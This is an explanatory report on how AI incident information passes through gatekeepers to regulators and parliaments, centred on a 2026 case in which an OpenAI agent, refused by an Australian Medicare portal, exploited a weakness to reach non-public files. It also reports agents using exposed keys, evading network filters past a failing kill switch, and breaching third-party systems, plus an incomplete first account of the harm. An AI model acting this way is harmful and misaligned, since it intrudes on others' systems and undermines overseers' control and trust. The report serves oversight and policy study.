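# How AI safety incidents, near misses and audit findings reach national legislatures and regulators

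## Incidents, near misses and audit findings, and the authorities that need them

AI incident reporting means passing information about failures of artificial intelligence (AI) systems from the people who first notice them to the bodies that can act on it. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have had such arrangements for decades, but in AI they are recent and patchy. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that by July 2025 only China and the European Union had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many tasks. California and New York have since passed their own laws.

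One reason to report AI incidents is that developers test a system before release mostly against failures they have thought of. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that real use brings deliberate attacks, unplanned uses and behaviour that no test had covered. The first person to notice such a failure is usually a developer's employee, a user, a victim or an outside tester. Regulators and legislators learn of it only if somebody tells them or they ask.

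### What counts as an incident

Suppose an AI system controls the arm of a warehouse robot. If the arm swings into a worker and breaks his wrist, that is an *AI incident*, an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction led to harm. If a colleague sees the arm start to move and cuts the power in time, that is a *near miss*, an event that could have caused harm but did not. If an outside inspector tests the robot and finds that the arm does not stop when a person steps within reach, that is an *audit finding*. The inspector can be a paid auditor, an independent evaluator or a public body, but not the team that built the system.

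Laws and databases define these categories differently. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, surveyed more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments before publishing its definitions. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) reserves "AI incident" for events that cause actual harm to health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to human and other protected rights, or to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an "AI hazard", a category that covers both near misses and much vaguer risks. So the broken wrist is an incident and the arm that stopped short is a hazard. The inspector's discovery is probably a hazard too, since the category includes elements of a system's design and operating context.

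The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, is narrower. It defines only the "serious incident". *Article 3*, as published on the European Commission's site, defines this as an incident that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This excludes near misses, and whether an injury such as a broken wrist counts depends on how "serious" is interpreted.

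By contrast, the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases that outsiders submit and editors check, includes *alleged* harm and near harm. Under Atherton and McGregor's (2026) *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, an event counts as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the injury. An event in which a worker cuts a robot's power qualifies, but one in which the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not, because the safeguard worked. The database is therefore not a good source for engineers who want to know how often such a safeguard activates.

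Audit findings fit worst of all. Atherton and McGregor normally leave out model errors and benchmark failures that stay inside testing, and they file a demonstrated weakness as an "issue" rather than an incident. The EU definition has no room for a test result either, because nobody has yet come to harm. Wei and Heim supply the underlying reason: a flaw is a condition of the system, whereas an incident is something that happens. Some flaws only outside experts can find, and Wei and Heim suggest that these may need a reporting system separate from the one for users and the public. The inspector may hold solid proof that the arm will not stop and still have nothing that qualifies as a serious incident. (California's SB 53, whose definition New York's RAISE Act adopts, does cover one kind of event before any harm: a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that materially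 raises catastrophic risk.)

In older fields, a rule that left out near misses would exclude most of the evidence. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm, and a separate estimate that near misses outnumber harmful events by up to 300 to 1. Nobody knows whether AI has a similar ratio. In an early classification of 100 cases in the AI Incident Database, 41 had caused harm, 15 were near misses and 44 were unclear. The low share of near misses probably reflects what gets into public sources more than what happens, since near misses, such as a robot arm stopping short, are less newsworthy. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI.

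### What each authority can do with the information

A regulator enforces rules against particular companies and products. For many AI systems in the EU, the regulators are market surveillance authorities, national bodies that can order a company to correct a dangerous system, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Article 73 of the AI Act will require providers of systems the Act classes as "high-risk" to report serious incidents to these authorities. In *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the European Commission lists early detection of risks, accountability and quick action among the aims of reporting. To act on an individual case, the regulator needs to know which company and which version of which product were involved, what happened and when. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the Commission's draft form asks for a serial or batch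 number and the software version at the start, and leaves the definitive cause for the final report.

Legislatures write rules, give agencies powers and money, and question people in public. One vivid case may get a subject onto a committee's agenda, but it is a poor guide to what the rule should be. Members also need to know how often the failure recurs, at how many companies, and whether existing law already deals with it. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out that existing regulators may be able to handle many of the problems a reporting system reveals, and that a review of their powers can show where new authority is needed.

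Some harms are visible only as a pattern. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, cite OpenAI's own figure that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Any one of their conversations may not look like an incident. Seeing such a pattern across companies requires consistent measurement, but OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic currently measure overlapping but different things. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* offers 29 criteria for describing a case, partly to help policymakers identify high-risk systems. Policymakers who wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed in the meantime, but those who act early may entrench rules that do not work. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the "evidence dilemma" in the second *International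 AI Safety Report*.

An AI safety institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute, is a government body that tests AI models but usually has no power to make or enforce rules. Its staff can try to reproduce a failure, check whether other models share it and build a test for it. They need more technical detail than a legislator would read, such as the exact model version, the instructions it received, the tools it could use and the logs of what it did. They also need reports from real use to check their own work. According to Bengio and colleagues, models now more often distinguish tests from real deployment, so testing before release can miss a dangerous capability.

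One report will rarely serve all of these bodies well. A company that expects a fine has reason to tell as little as it can, and Wei and Heim find that systems built both for learning and for holding companies to account are rare. American aviation separates the two. The Federal Aviation Administration regulates airlines, but its voluntary Aviation Safety Reporting System is run by the space agency NASA, which cannot punish them. NASA removes identifying details from the reports and has received more than two million since 1975. A safety institute could play the same role for AI, but a receiving body without power to punish is evidently not enough to make companies take part. When the American railway regulator copied the system, also with NASA in charge, only 23 of some 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers, who compete hard and guard technical information,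 would be more willing.

### The path from event to legislature

Between the warehouse floor and a change in the law there are seven steps.

1. *The event happens.* A system harms someone, or nearly does, or fails an outside examiner's test.
2. *Someone detects it.* Software catches only part of what goes wrong. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.
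3. *Someone classifies it.* Is this an incident at all, how serious is it, and does any rule apply?
4. *Someone decides to tell.* The choice of whom to tell matters as much as the choice to speak. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% of the time and a government agency 10% of the time.
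5. *An agency receives and sorts the report.* If the threshold for reporting is too low, staff have to dig the dangerous cases out from under ordinary product complaints.
6. *The agency passes it up,* to senior officials, to ministers or to another body. In the EU, Article 73 of the AI Act makes national authorities notify the Commission of any serious incident at once, whether or not they have acted on it.
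7. *A legislature takes it up,* in a question, an inquiry or a bill.

The third step is easy to overlook because discarded cases leave so little trace. Gomez and colleagues tried to make it visible by writing a sequence of eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident calls for an international response, then applying it to ten incidents. They classed five as cases to escalate and two as alerts, and discarded three. One of the discarded cases was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which they had included specifically as a near miss. They chose the ten cases to cover different risks, so the numbers are not rates, and a case that needs no international response may still matter a great deal to a national regulator. The exercise does show how an early gap affects later steps. If no one holds the data, no one can score the harm, and a threshold that depends on the score will never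 trigger.

Not everything passes through all seven steps. A newspaper story can reach a member of parliament before any agency has opened a file, and a subpoena, a legal order to produce documents or testify, starts from the authority's end. These are the main channels:

| Channel | Who sets it going | What it carries |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory report | A company under a legal duty | Events that meet the legal definition |
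| Voluntary disclosure | A company, by choice | Whatever the company is willing to tell |
| Employee, victim or press | Someone outside the company's official line | What that person saw or can document |
| Audit | An auditor, evaluator or public inspector | Test results and weaknesses, often before any harm |
| Compelled disclosure | An authority with the power to demand information | Answers to what the authority knew to ask |
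| Hearing | A legislative committee | Testimony, mostly in public |

### How to judge a channel

Each of these channels can be judged by what share of events reaches the authorities, how long that takes, and how much detail is preserved.

Some cases are lost at each step on the way to the legislature, and these losses multiply. Suppose that detection, classification, the decision to report, the agency's sorting and referral to the legislature each let through 80% of the cases that reach them. Only about 33% (0.8⁵) would then reach the legislature, although no single step looks bad. The 80% is invented, and real steps will differ, but the arithmetic shows why improving one step may do little to increase the share that reaches the legislature.

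Measuring the share of events that reach an authority requires a count of the events themselves, not just the reports. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the US reach the regulator's reporting systems. Most of the reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. No comparable count exists for AI. Where two channels work independently, their overlap gives a rough estimate of the total, by the method biologists use for animal populations. If an agency holds 40 events, a press-based database holds 60, and 20 appear in both, the estimated total is 40 × 60 ÷ 20 = 120, and the agency has received a third of them. In AI the two sources are hardly independent, since a press story may prompt the company to report. That inflates the overlap and makes the agency's share look larger than it is.

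How long a report takes depends on the starting point. The Commission's draft form has separate fields for the dates an incident began, ended and was detected, but Sidhu and colleagues note that it does not formally define them. The legal deadlines, which range from 24 hours to 15 days, cover only the time between the company learning of an incident and reporting it to the agency. If a failure goes unnoticed for a year and the company then reports it within two days, the company can meet its deadline even though the regulator learns of the failure a year after it began. Faster reports also contain less detail, because a company that must report within days will not yet know the cause. The usual compromise is a quick first notice that the company amends as it investigates, an approach Wei and Heim think may suit severe AI incidents.

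How much detail a report needs depends on who receives it. The AI Incident Database describes a case in a paragraph of about 500 characters, with the source documents attached. A legislator's staff can use these descriptions to count and compare cases, but a safety institute could not reproduce a failure from the paragraph alone. Similarly, an engineer can learn from an anonymous report, but a regulator who cannot ask the sender questions may be unable to build a case.

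## How gatekeeping works, shown on the Medicare portal breach of 2026

Information about an AI incident passes several *gates* on its way to a legislature. A gate is a point at which a person, rule or procedure determines whether the information goes further, and a *gatekeeper* is whoever decides this. For example, an engineer who decides that a finding is too uncertain to report is a gatekeeper. A gate can also be a routine, such as the hour at which an agency opens its mail. Few gates leave records, but almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about an Australian case from 2026 later became public.

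### The breach and the email

The agency Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. One of the agency's websites, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, gives researchers aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies. In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an internal model that it did not intend to release and that ran without the full safeguards of its public products. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes the company's description of the model's task, which was to use published statistics to find out what the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions. The model worked as an *agent*, meaning it could take steps such as visiting websites on its own. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent found a weakness and reached files that were not public.

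Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the breach to 18 June. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline that the Australian Computer Society's magazine, Information Age, compiled from the documents, puts it at about 4 or 5 am on Friday 19 June, Australian time. Time zones probably explain the difference.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The breach would probably not have been a serious incident under the EU AI Act. But Marles said it was the first known case of an AI agent getting into the Australian government's systems without permission, so it mattered more as a warning than for the damage done.

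OpenAI did not notice the breach at the time. In July its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company then searched billions of earlier training and evaluation runs for similar behaviour. By 12 August its security team had written up the Medicare case. At 2.42am on Thursday 10 September, Australian time, OpenAI emailed Services Australia about a "security vulnerability", using an address the agency keeps for tip-offs from the public. The company offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

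Nobody at the agency noticed the email that day. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, later said that staff checked the inbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The cyber security team found the email at 2.12pm on Friday, 35½ hours after it arrived. A daily check should have found it sooner, so either Thursday's check missed it or nobody looked after 2.42am that day. After the weekend the team began to test whether the weakness was real. On Tuesday 15 September it confirmed that it was, and the agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber security for the government. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September, nine days after the email arrived.

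Even then the government knew little. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post relaying Guardian reporting, says that Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, 12 days after the company had offered them. A technical briefing took place the same day. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports Gallagher saying that until then the government had not been confident it knew what the agent had done. Albanese announced the breach in New York on 24 September, Australian time, after a phone call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The documents show government staffers worrying that OpenAI might go public before they were ready. By this point the government was also a gatekeeper, because it was deciding when Australians would hear about the breach.

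### Where the days went

The table counts calendar days in Australian time.

| Gate | From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI notices the intrusion | 19 June | 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI tells the agency | 12 August | 10 September | 29 |
| Agency staff read the email | 10 September | 11 September | 1 |
| The agency confirms the weakness | 11 September | 15 September | 4 |
| The prime minister's office learns of it | 15 September | 19 September | 4 |
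| The government tells the public | 19 September | 24 September | 5 |

The whole process took 97 days, and the news reached the prime minister's office after 92. Most newspapers gave a figure of 84 days, counting from 18 June to the email. The documents date OpenAI's discovery to 12 August or earlier, so the 54 days are a maximum and the 29 days a minimum. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives 11 August.

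Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long and that it had written to a public mailbox. The mailbox added little to the delay. If Services Australia had read, confirmed and passed on the email within the hour, the prime minister's office would have known after 83 days instead of 92. The 29 days at OpenAI are harder to excuse. The weakness was still there when the agency tested for it on 15 September, so for about a month OpenAI knew of a hole in a government website that the website's owner did not know about and that anyone else could have found and used.

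ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes OpenAI as attributing the gap to "validating and investigating the facts". On 28 September the company apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that post, OpenAI had meant to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

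A month of checking did not produce a final account, though wanting to get the facts right is a respectable reason for waiting. The email of 10 September said that the review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials (passwords and access keys). According to IT-Online, the later statement lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Unless OpenAI used the word in two senses, Services Australia waited four weeks for an email that still needed correcting. The first account of the other websites that OpenAI's agents had visited also needed correcting. On the day of the announcement, Marles described the agents' dealings with three of them as "entirely normal". Four days later, OpenAI reported that agents had used an exposed access key at the Victorian health department, and had tried and failed to get round access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and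 Welfare.

### The hearing and the documents

The Australian parliament's Joint Select Committee on AI questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October, 12 days after the announcement. Altman declined to appear, and the company sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who opened with an apology. According to *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (Information Age, 2026), Kwon explained that OpenAI had wanted to understand more before it spoke to those affected, and concluded that it is "better to inform even with partial information". *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that he promised immediate notice and regular updates in future, and said that OpenAI was reviewing its agents' testing back to November 2025.

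Kwon conceded that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent its email. By then the known total had risen to at least five federal and state websites, and OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations around the world of similar incidents. Outsiders cannot tell how many cases the company has yet to find.

Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said at the same hearing that the company had looked for unauthorised access to Australian government systems and found none. He said it would have told the government of any "within a matter of days or sooner". The government was considering a duty to report such incidents, and both companies said they would welcome one.

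Parliament got the dated record of what had happened inside the government through a request from Senator Fatima Payman of Western Australia. She asked for the correspondence, and Gallagher released it on 23 November, 60 days after the announcement. Egan's *Aged Care Minister Sam Rae offers "private briefing"* describes an earlier request by Payman that failed, for documents on aged care technology spending. The minister refused it as too onerous because it covered 130,000 pages, and offered her a private briefing instead. A minister who holds the documents is therefore also a gatekeeper, though a narrow request about a single event is harder to refuse.

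### Why a gatekeeper holds something back

The idea of gatekeeping comes from the psychologist Kurt Lewin's research during the Second World War on how to persuade American families to eat differently. In *Forces behind Food Habits and Methods of Change* (1943), he traced food to the table through channels such as the grocery shop and the garden. Each channel has gates, where a person or an impartial rule determines what gets through. Housewives controlled most of the gates, so Lewin thought a campaign to change eating habits had to reach them.

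Lewin also noticed that the forces on an item can change direction once it is through the gate. A high price discourages a shopper from buying a good cut of meat, but once she has bought it, the price makes her determined to see it eaten. In *Frontiers in Group Dynamics* (1947), Lewin suggested that news passes through a group in a similar way.

The 29 days at OpenAI fit this rather well. While only OpenAI knew of the breach, its seriousness was a reason to wait until the facts were firm, because a mistaken or incomplete admission to a foreign government is embarrassing. Once the prime minister's office knew, the same seriousness led to a telephone call between Albanese and Altman, a press conference and a hearing, all within 17 days. Services Australia's daily check is one of Lewin's impartial rules, since it delays an urgent email and a hoax equally. But Lewin's theory does not explain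 the first 54 days, because his channels start with food that somebody can see and choose, and nobody had seen the intrusion until August.

Early research on news followed Lewin in looking for the person at the gate. For *The "Gate Keeper"* (1950), David Manning White asked an editor at a small American newspaper to note why he rejected stories from the news agencies. The editor rejected about nine-tenths of them, and many of his reasons were matters of taste. The journalism scholar Pamela Shoemaker thought this focus on one person was too narrow. Her book *Gatekeeping* (1991) distinguishes five levels of selection: the individual, the routines of the work, the organisation, outside institutions such as governments and advertisers, and society as a whole. Her definition of gatekeeping covers how people shape and time a message as well as whether they let it through.

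Routine explains more of the Medicare case than personality does. Security researchers who find a vulnerability in a website commonly report it to a dedicated address, and OpenAI did the same. Its email accurately described a vulnerability. It could just as accurately have said that OpenAI's own model had broken into a government system, but a message like that would more naturally have gone to the national cyber authorities or a minister. Because OpenAI classified the incident as a vulnerability, its report went to an inbox that staff opened once a day. Shoemaker's organisational level matters too. On 16 September OpenAI published six reports of *misaligned* behaviour, meaning that its models had acted in ways people did not intend. The Medicare case was not among them, which Tom's Hardware attributes to the "Slow Track", a company procedure for cases that affect a third party.

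Almost any outcome fits at least one of the five levels afterwards, so the levels are more convincing when someone tests them against each other. *Individual and Routine Forces in Gatekeeping* (Shoemaker, Eichholz and colleagues, 2001) tested two of the levels on newspaper coverage of bills in the US Congress. A bill's newsworthiness, which journalists judge by routine, predicted how much coverage it got, but the journalists' personal characteristics did not. If the same is true of incident reports, replacing a careless official will help less than changing the address list for the reports.

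### A rule for forwarding

A simple formula captures the choice at a gate. A gatekeeper forwards a report when

*p × L > c*

where *p* is the probability that the report describes a real problem, *L* is the loss if the problem is real and nobody acts, and *c* is the cost of forwarding. The cost includes staff time, but also embarrassment and legal risk. (After OpenAI's email the Australian government began to examine whether the company had committed a crime.) All the numbers that follow are illustrative.

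Suppose *p* is 10%, *L* is $1 million and *c* is $20,000. The expected loss from silence is $100,000, so the report should go forward. But much of the loss falls on other people. If the gatekeeper would bear only a tenth of that loss, it compares $10,000 with $20,000 and keeps quiet, even if no one there is malicious.

A legal duty to report adds a penalty for silence. With a fine *F* and a probability *q* that the authority finds out, the rule becomes *p × L + q × F > c*, where *L* now counts only the gatekeeper's own share of the loss. To change the decision, *q* has to be above 1% for a fine of $1 million and above 20% for a fine of $50,000. Kwon's concession affects the estimate of *q*. If nobody outside OpenAI would have discovered the breach, *q* was close to zero, and even a large fine would have given the company little reason to disclose it. OpenAI disclosed it without facing such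 a fine, so the formula must leave something out. Perhaps the company expected the story to leak, or its staff thought that Services Australia ought to know.

The receiving agency sets *p* too low for some messages. If most messages to an inbox are hoaxes or trivial, staff reasonably give each new one a low probability until they have checked it. An email from a large AI company's security team deserves a much higher probability, but staff who check the inbox once a day treat it like any other message. A separate address for developers would let the agency use what it knows about the sender.

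The formula also leaves out time. A gatekeeper who waits gets a better estimate of *p*, which is essentially OpenAI's defence. But waiting is harmless only if *L* stays constant. The hole in the portal stayed open through August and September, so *L* grew with each extra day of checking, and most of the increase fell on Services Australia.

### Demands on a political system

Political scientist David Easton's *A Systems Analysis of Political Life* (1965) treats politics as a system that turns demands and support into decisions. A want becomes a demand only when somebody voices it to those who can decide. Gatekeepers at the edge of the system, such as parties, interest groups and officials, control how many demands enter, and they combine similar ones. Easton thought a system needs gatekeepers because without them the authorities would face more demands than they could process, or demands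 too complicated to deal with in the time they have.

The national auditor found that Services Australia's privacy incidents rose from 3,646 in 2020–21 to 11,413 in 2024–25, according to IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*. Between July 2019 and June 2025, the agency processed only 27% of confirmed data breaches within the required time. Privacy breaches and security tip-offs go through different processes, so these figures do not explain what happened to OpenAI's email. But they make it easier to understand why an overstretched agency would check an inbox that received many hoaxes once a day.

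Easton's distinction between wants and demands is even more helpful. In its email, OpenAI reported a technical fault and made no political request. Technical staff tested the fault, fixed what they could and told other technical staff. The breach became a political matter only when it reached people whose job is to see it that way. That happened about four days after the agency had confirmed the weakness, a delay that didn't require anyone to suppress information.

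Easton's account does not cover the 83 days before the email, because the information was still inside a private company and had not reached the edge of the political system. He also says less about gatekeeping that protects the gatekeepers. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that keeping awkward questions off the agenda is a form of power. The last five days may be an example, since staffers were anxious to choose the moment of the announcement. The delay may also have a more ordinary explanation, because the government got its technical briefing only two days before Albanese spoke.

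### Periphery and centre

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas was more interested in where political problems come from than in overload. *Between Facts and Norms* (1992) borrows a model from the sociologist Bernhard Peters. Parliament, the courts, and the government and its administration form the centre, where binding decisions can be made. Associations, universities, companies and citizens' groups form the periphery. A concern has to pass from the periphery to the centre through parliamentary and legal procedures, which Habermas, after Peters, calls *sluices*, before it can lead to a binding decision.

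In this account, the centre usually runs on routine. Courts give judgments and officials process files with little outside attention. But the periphery is better at noticing new problems, and when it persuades enough people that something is wrong, the centre has to leave its routine and justify itself in public. Habermas gives the examples of nuclear power and genetic engineering, whose risks concerned citizens and critical experts raised before parliaments did.

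The Medicare case clearly shows the change from routine to public justification. Before 24 September the breach was a file that security analysts were working on. Afterwards there was a government taskforce, an inquiry into possible crimes, a televised apology and more support for an AI safety law in 2027. The beginning of the case does not fit Habermas's account, because the periphery noticed nothing. Researchers and academics used the portal for their work, but they had no way to see that an agent had been in the files behind it. Only OpenAI, which kept the logs, could see that. A company does belong to the periphery, but Habermas thought the periphery was sensitive to problems because so many people there experience them at first hand and can talk about them freely. Neither condition holds when the only trace of an event is in one company's records.

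A defender of Habermas could fairly reply that he was also setting a standard: binding decisions are legitimate when they answer to concerns raised from the periphery through proper procedures. By that standard, a gap between the theory and the facts is a failing of the political process, not of the theory. Australia's debate about an AI law drew on an event that a company had found, described and reported when it chose to, and that the government then announced when it was ready. Payman's request let outsiders check only the part of the story that the government held.

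### Patrols and alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, a 1984 paper by Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, distinguishes two ways the US Congress can supervise federal agencies. In a *police patrol*, legislators examine a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative to see whether anything is wrong. With a *fire alarm*, they set up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine what agencies do and complain if they object. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress had mostly chosen fire alarms, in answer to scholars who complained that it neglected its duty to supervise agencies.

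McCubbins and Schwartz gave several reasons why legislators prefer alarms to patrols. On patrol, legislators spend most of their time on conduct that troubles nobody, and because they can only examine a sample, they miss many violations. Alarms bring them cases that somebody cares about, let them take credit for fixing the problem, and leave much of the work and expense of finding violations to the people who complain.

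Services Australia's inbox is a modest fire alarm, and it depends on the people affected noticing the problem. The victim was a government agency with a security centre that runs around the clock, yet it noticed nothing for 83 days. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the official investigation would also ask why government systems had missed the breach. OpenAI, whose model had caused the breach, finally raised the alarm. The theory helps to explain why the agency relied on a cheap inbox, and why ministers and parliament moved quickly once the alarm had reached them. It does not explain the 54 days, except by showing that an alarm fails when the people meant to raise it cannot detect the problem.

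OpenAI found the breach through a patrol of its own. Information Age reported that the company was spending more than US$500,000 a day and using about 7,000 specialised processors to search some 50 petabytes of data for misaligned behaviour. A government would struggle to pay for that, and would first need access to the data. The national auditor's inquiry into Services Australia was also a patrol. It found real faults in how the agency handled privacy, but the trouble in June came from elsewhere. McCubbins and Schwartz described this weakness of sampling.

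Later work has qualified the claim that legislators prefer alarms. Joel Aberbach (1990), in *Keeping a Watchful Eye*, found that congressional oversight had grown steeply since the 1960s and that committee staff looked for information instead of waiting for complaints. Arthur Lupia and McCubbins himself revisited the theory in *Learning from Oversight* (1994) and concluded that an alarm is informative if the person raising it shares the legislator's interests, faces a penalty for lying, or has to go to some expense to raise it.

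OpenAI's email exposed the company to a criminal inquiry and a public rebuke, so its admissions were credible. Its denials were less credible, because a sender who wants to limit the damage has every reason to write that its review "found no evidence" of something worse. The sentence about credentials was the one that did not hold up. An agency that receives a company's report on itself can act on the admissions at once, but should ask for the evidence behind the reassurances. OpenAI had offered such evidence in the same email.

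### Gates in a row and gates side by side

Losses at successive gates compound. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the developer has to notice an event and decide to report it to the agency, and that the agency has to take the report seriously and pass it to ministers. If each of these four gates lets through 70% of cases, ministers hear of 24% of events (0.7⁴).

A second channel helps because a case is lost only if both channels lose it. If the second also lets through 24% of cases and fails independently of the first, the chance that a case gets through at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.24)², or 42%. Raising any one of the four gates in a single channel to 100% would bring the total to only 34%.

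The gain depends on the channels being independent. If both rely on the developer to notice the event, the developer notices only 30% of such events, and each channel passes on 80% of what it gets, then one channel alone again delivers 24% (0.3 × 0.8). Two deliver 0.3 × (1 − 0.2²), or 29%, and adding more channels could never raise the total above 30%. The shared gate matters less when it stops fewer events. If the developer notices 70% of events, and each channel has three further gates that each pass 70%, two channels still deliver 40%, nearly as much as if they were independent.

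In September 2026 the Australian government could have heard about the breach through the inbox or from the misalignment reports that OpenAI published on 16 September. Bot Mutiny adds that Marles met Altman earlier that month and that, by Marles's account, Altman did not mention the breach. Of these three channels, only the inbox carried news of the breach, and all three depended on OpenAI's review of its old logs. The attack on Hugging Face prompted that review, and without it the government might not have heard about the breach through any of them.

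Unlike losses, delays add up across successive gates, which is how 54, 29 and 9 days came to 92. When channels run in parallel, the overall delay is that of the fastest one. If Services Australia had searched its own logs once a month and recognised the intrusion, it would have known by about 19 July, 53 days before OpenAI's email and more than three weeks before OpenAI recorded the case.

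## How a developer detects an incident and decides whom to tell

A developer can catch a failure while the model is running or find it afterwards in stored records. Staff then judge how serious it is, lawyers check whether any law requires a report, and someone decides whom to tell. OpenAI missed the Medicare breach while it was happening and then spent about a month on the later steps.

### Live monitoring

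Developers monitor their models in layers. Sidhu and colleagues describe fast automatic filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs, slower and more thorough programs that examine whatever the filters flag, and other programs that periodically search the logs. The fast filters can block a harmful answer before anyone receives it, but they can miss failures that show up only across many interactions.

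An alert is useful only if somebody can act on it. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model in training bypassed network filters and contacted an outside chatbot. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic "kill switch" then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it manually.

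Monitoring also misses incidents in places that nobody thought to monitor. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a gap on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had not considered these platforms. The company thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, but it changed its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low" and concluded that other unknown gaps were now more likely. In April, a tip from outside the company revealed a second problem on the same platforms.

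*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used Microsoft's internal database to compare hundreds of thousands of incidents in its generative AI cloud services, from June 2020 to February 2024, with an equal number from its other cloud services. People, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, as mentioned earlier, but only 13.7% of the others. The false-alarm rate was also higher for generative AI, at 11.0% against 3.8%.

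Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to two factors. Almost half of the generative AI services (45.9%) were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from older ones. A monitor that tracks response times and failed requests cannot detect when a chatbot promptly gives a wrong or inappropriate answer, so users often have to report those answers.

Most of the incidents were ordinary service faults, so the 38.3% figure doesn't measure how often monitors miss dangerous AI behaviour. In the sample of severe cases that the researchers read closely, 49.8% were performance problems, 35.7% were failed deployments and only 14.5% involved invalid output. The 38.3% also includes incidents reported by Microsoft's own engineers, so it is not the share that outsiders found. All the data come from one company and end more than two years before the agent incidents of 2026. The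 database omits incidents that both people and monitors missed, so it can't show how many there were, which is what a regulator would most like to know.

### Searching the logs

Stored logs let a developer search for a kind of failure nobody had thought of when the model ran. Anthropic began such a search in July 2026, according to a company statement quoted in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026). The company first reviewed cybersecurity evaluations, in which testers ask a model to attack a practice system and internet access should be off. It later added a much wider range of tests in which its model Claude could have reached the internet.

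The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the scan missed a separate batch of affected transcripts. The fourth incident happened in January 2026, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system. Anthropic disclosed it in September, about eight months later.

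Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000. If a person needed five minutes to read each transcript, the whole set would take 11,750 hours, or more than six years of full-time work. Developers therefore rely on automatic searches, which make mistakes of their own. A search that wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless transcripts would give staff about 1,410 false leads along with the three real ones. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% would leave 141 false leads, but a stricter search is also more likely to overlook a real case. (The reading time and the error rates are illustrative.)

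A developer also can't review logs it hasn't kept. But keeping them puts privacy at risk, and Sidhu and colleagues note that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information even from pseudonymised data. Records of training and testing can also contain users' private data. OpenAI's agents posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites. The users had not opted out of letting OpenAI train on their data.

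### Sorting by severity, and the "tens of thousands"

A search flags many events, which staff then have to sort. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, an Axios report based on unnamed sources, wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which a model had done something outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as bypassing a guardrail or hijacking a website.

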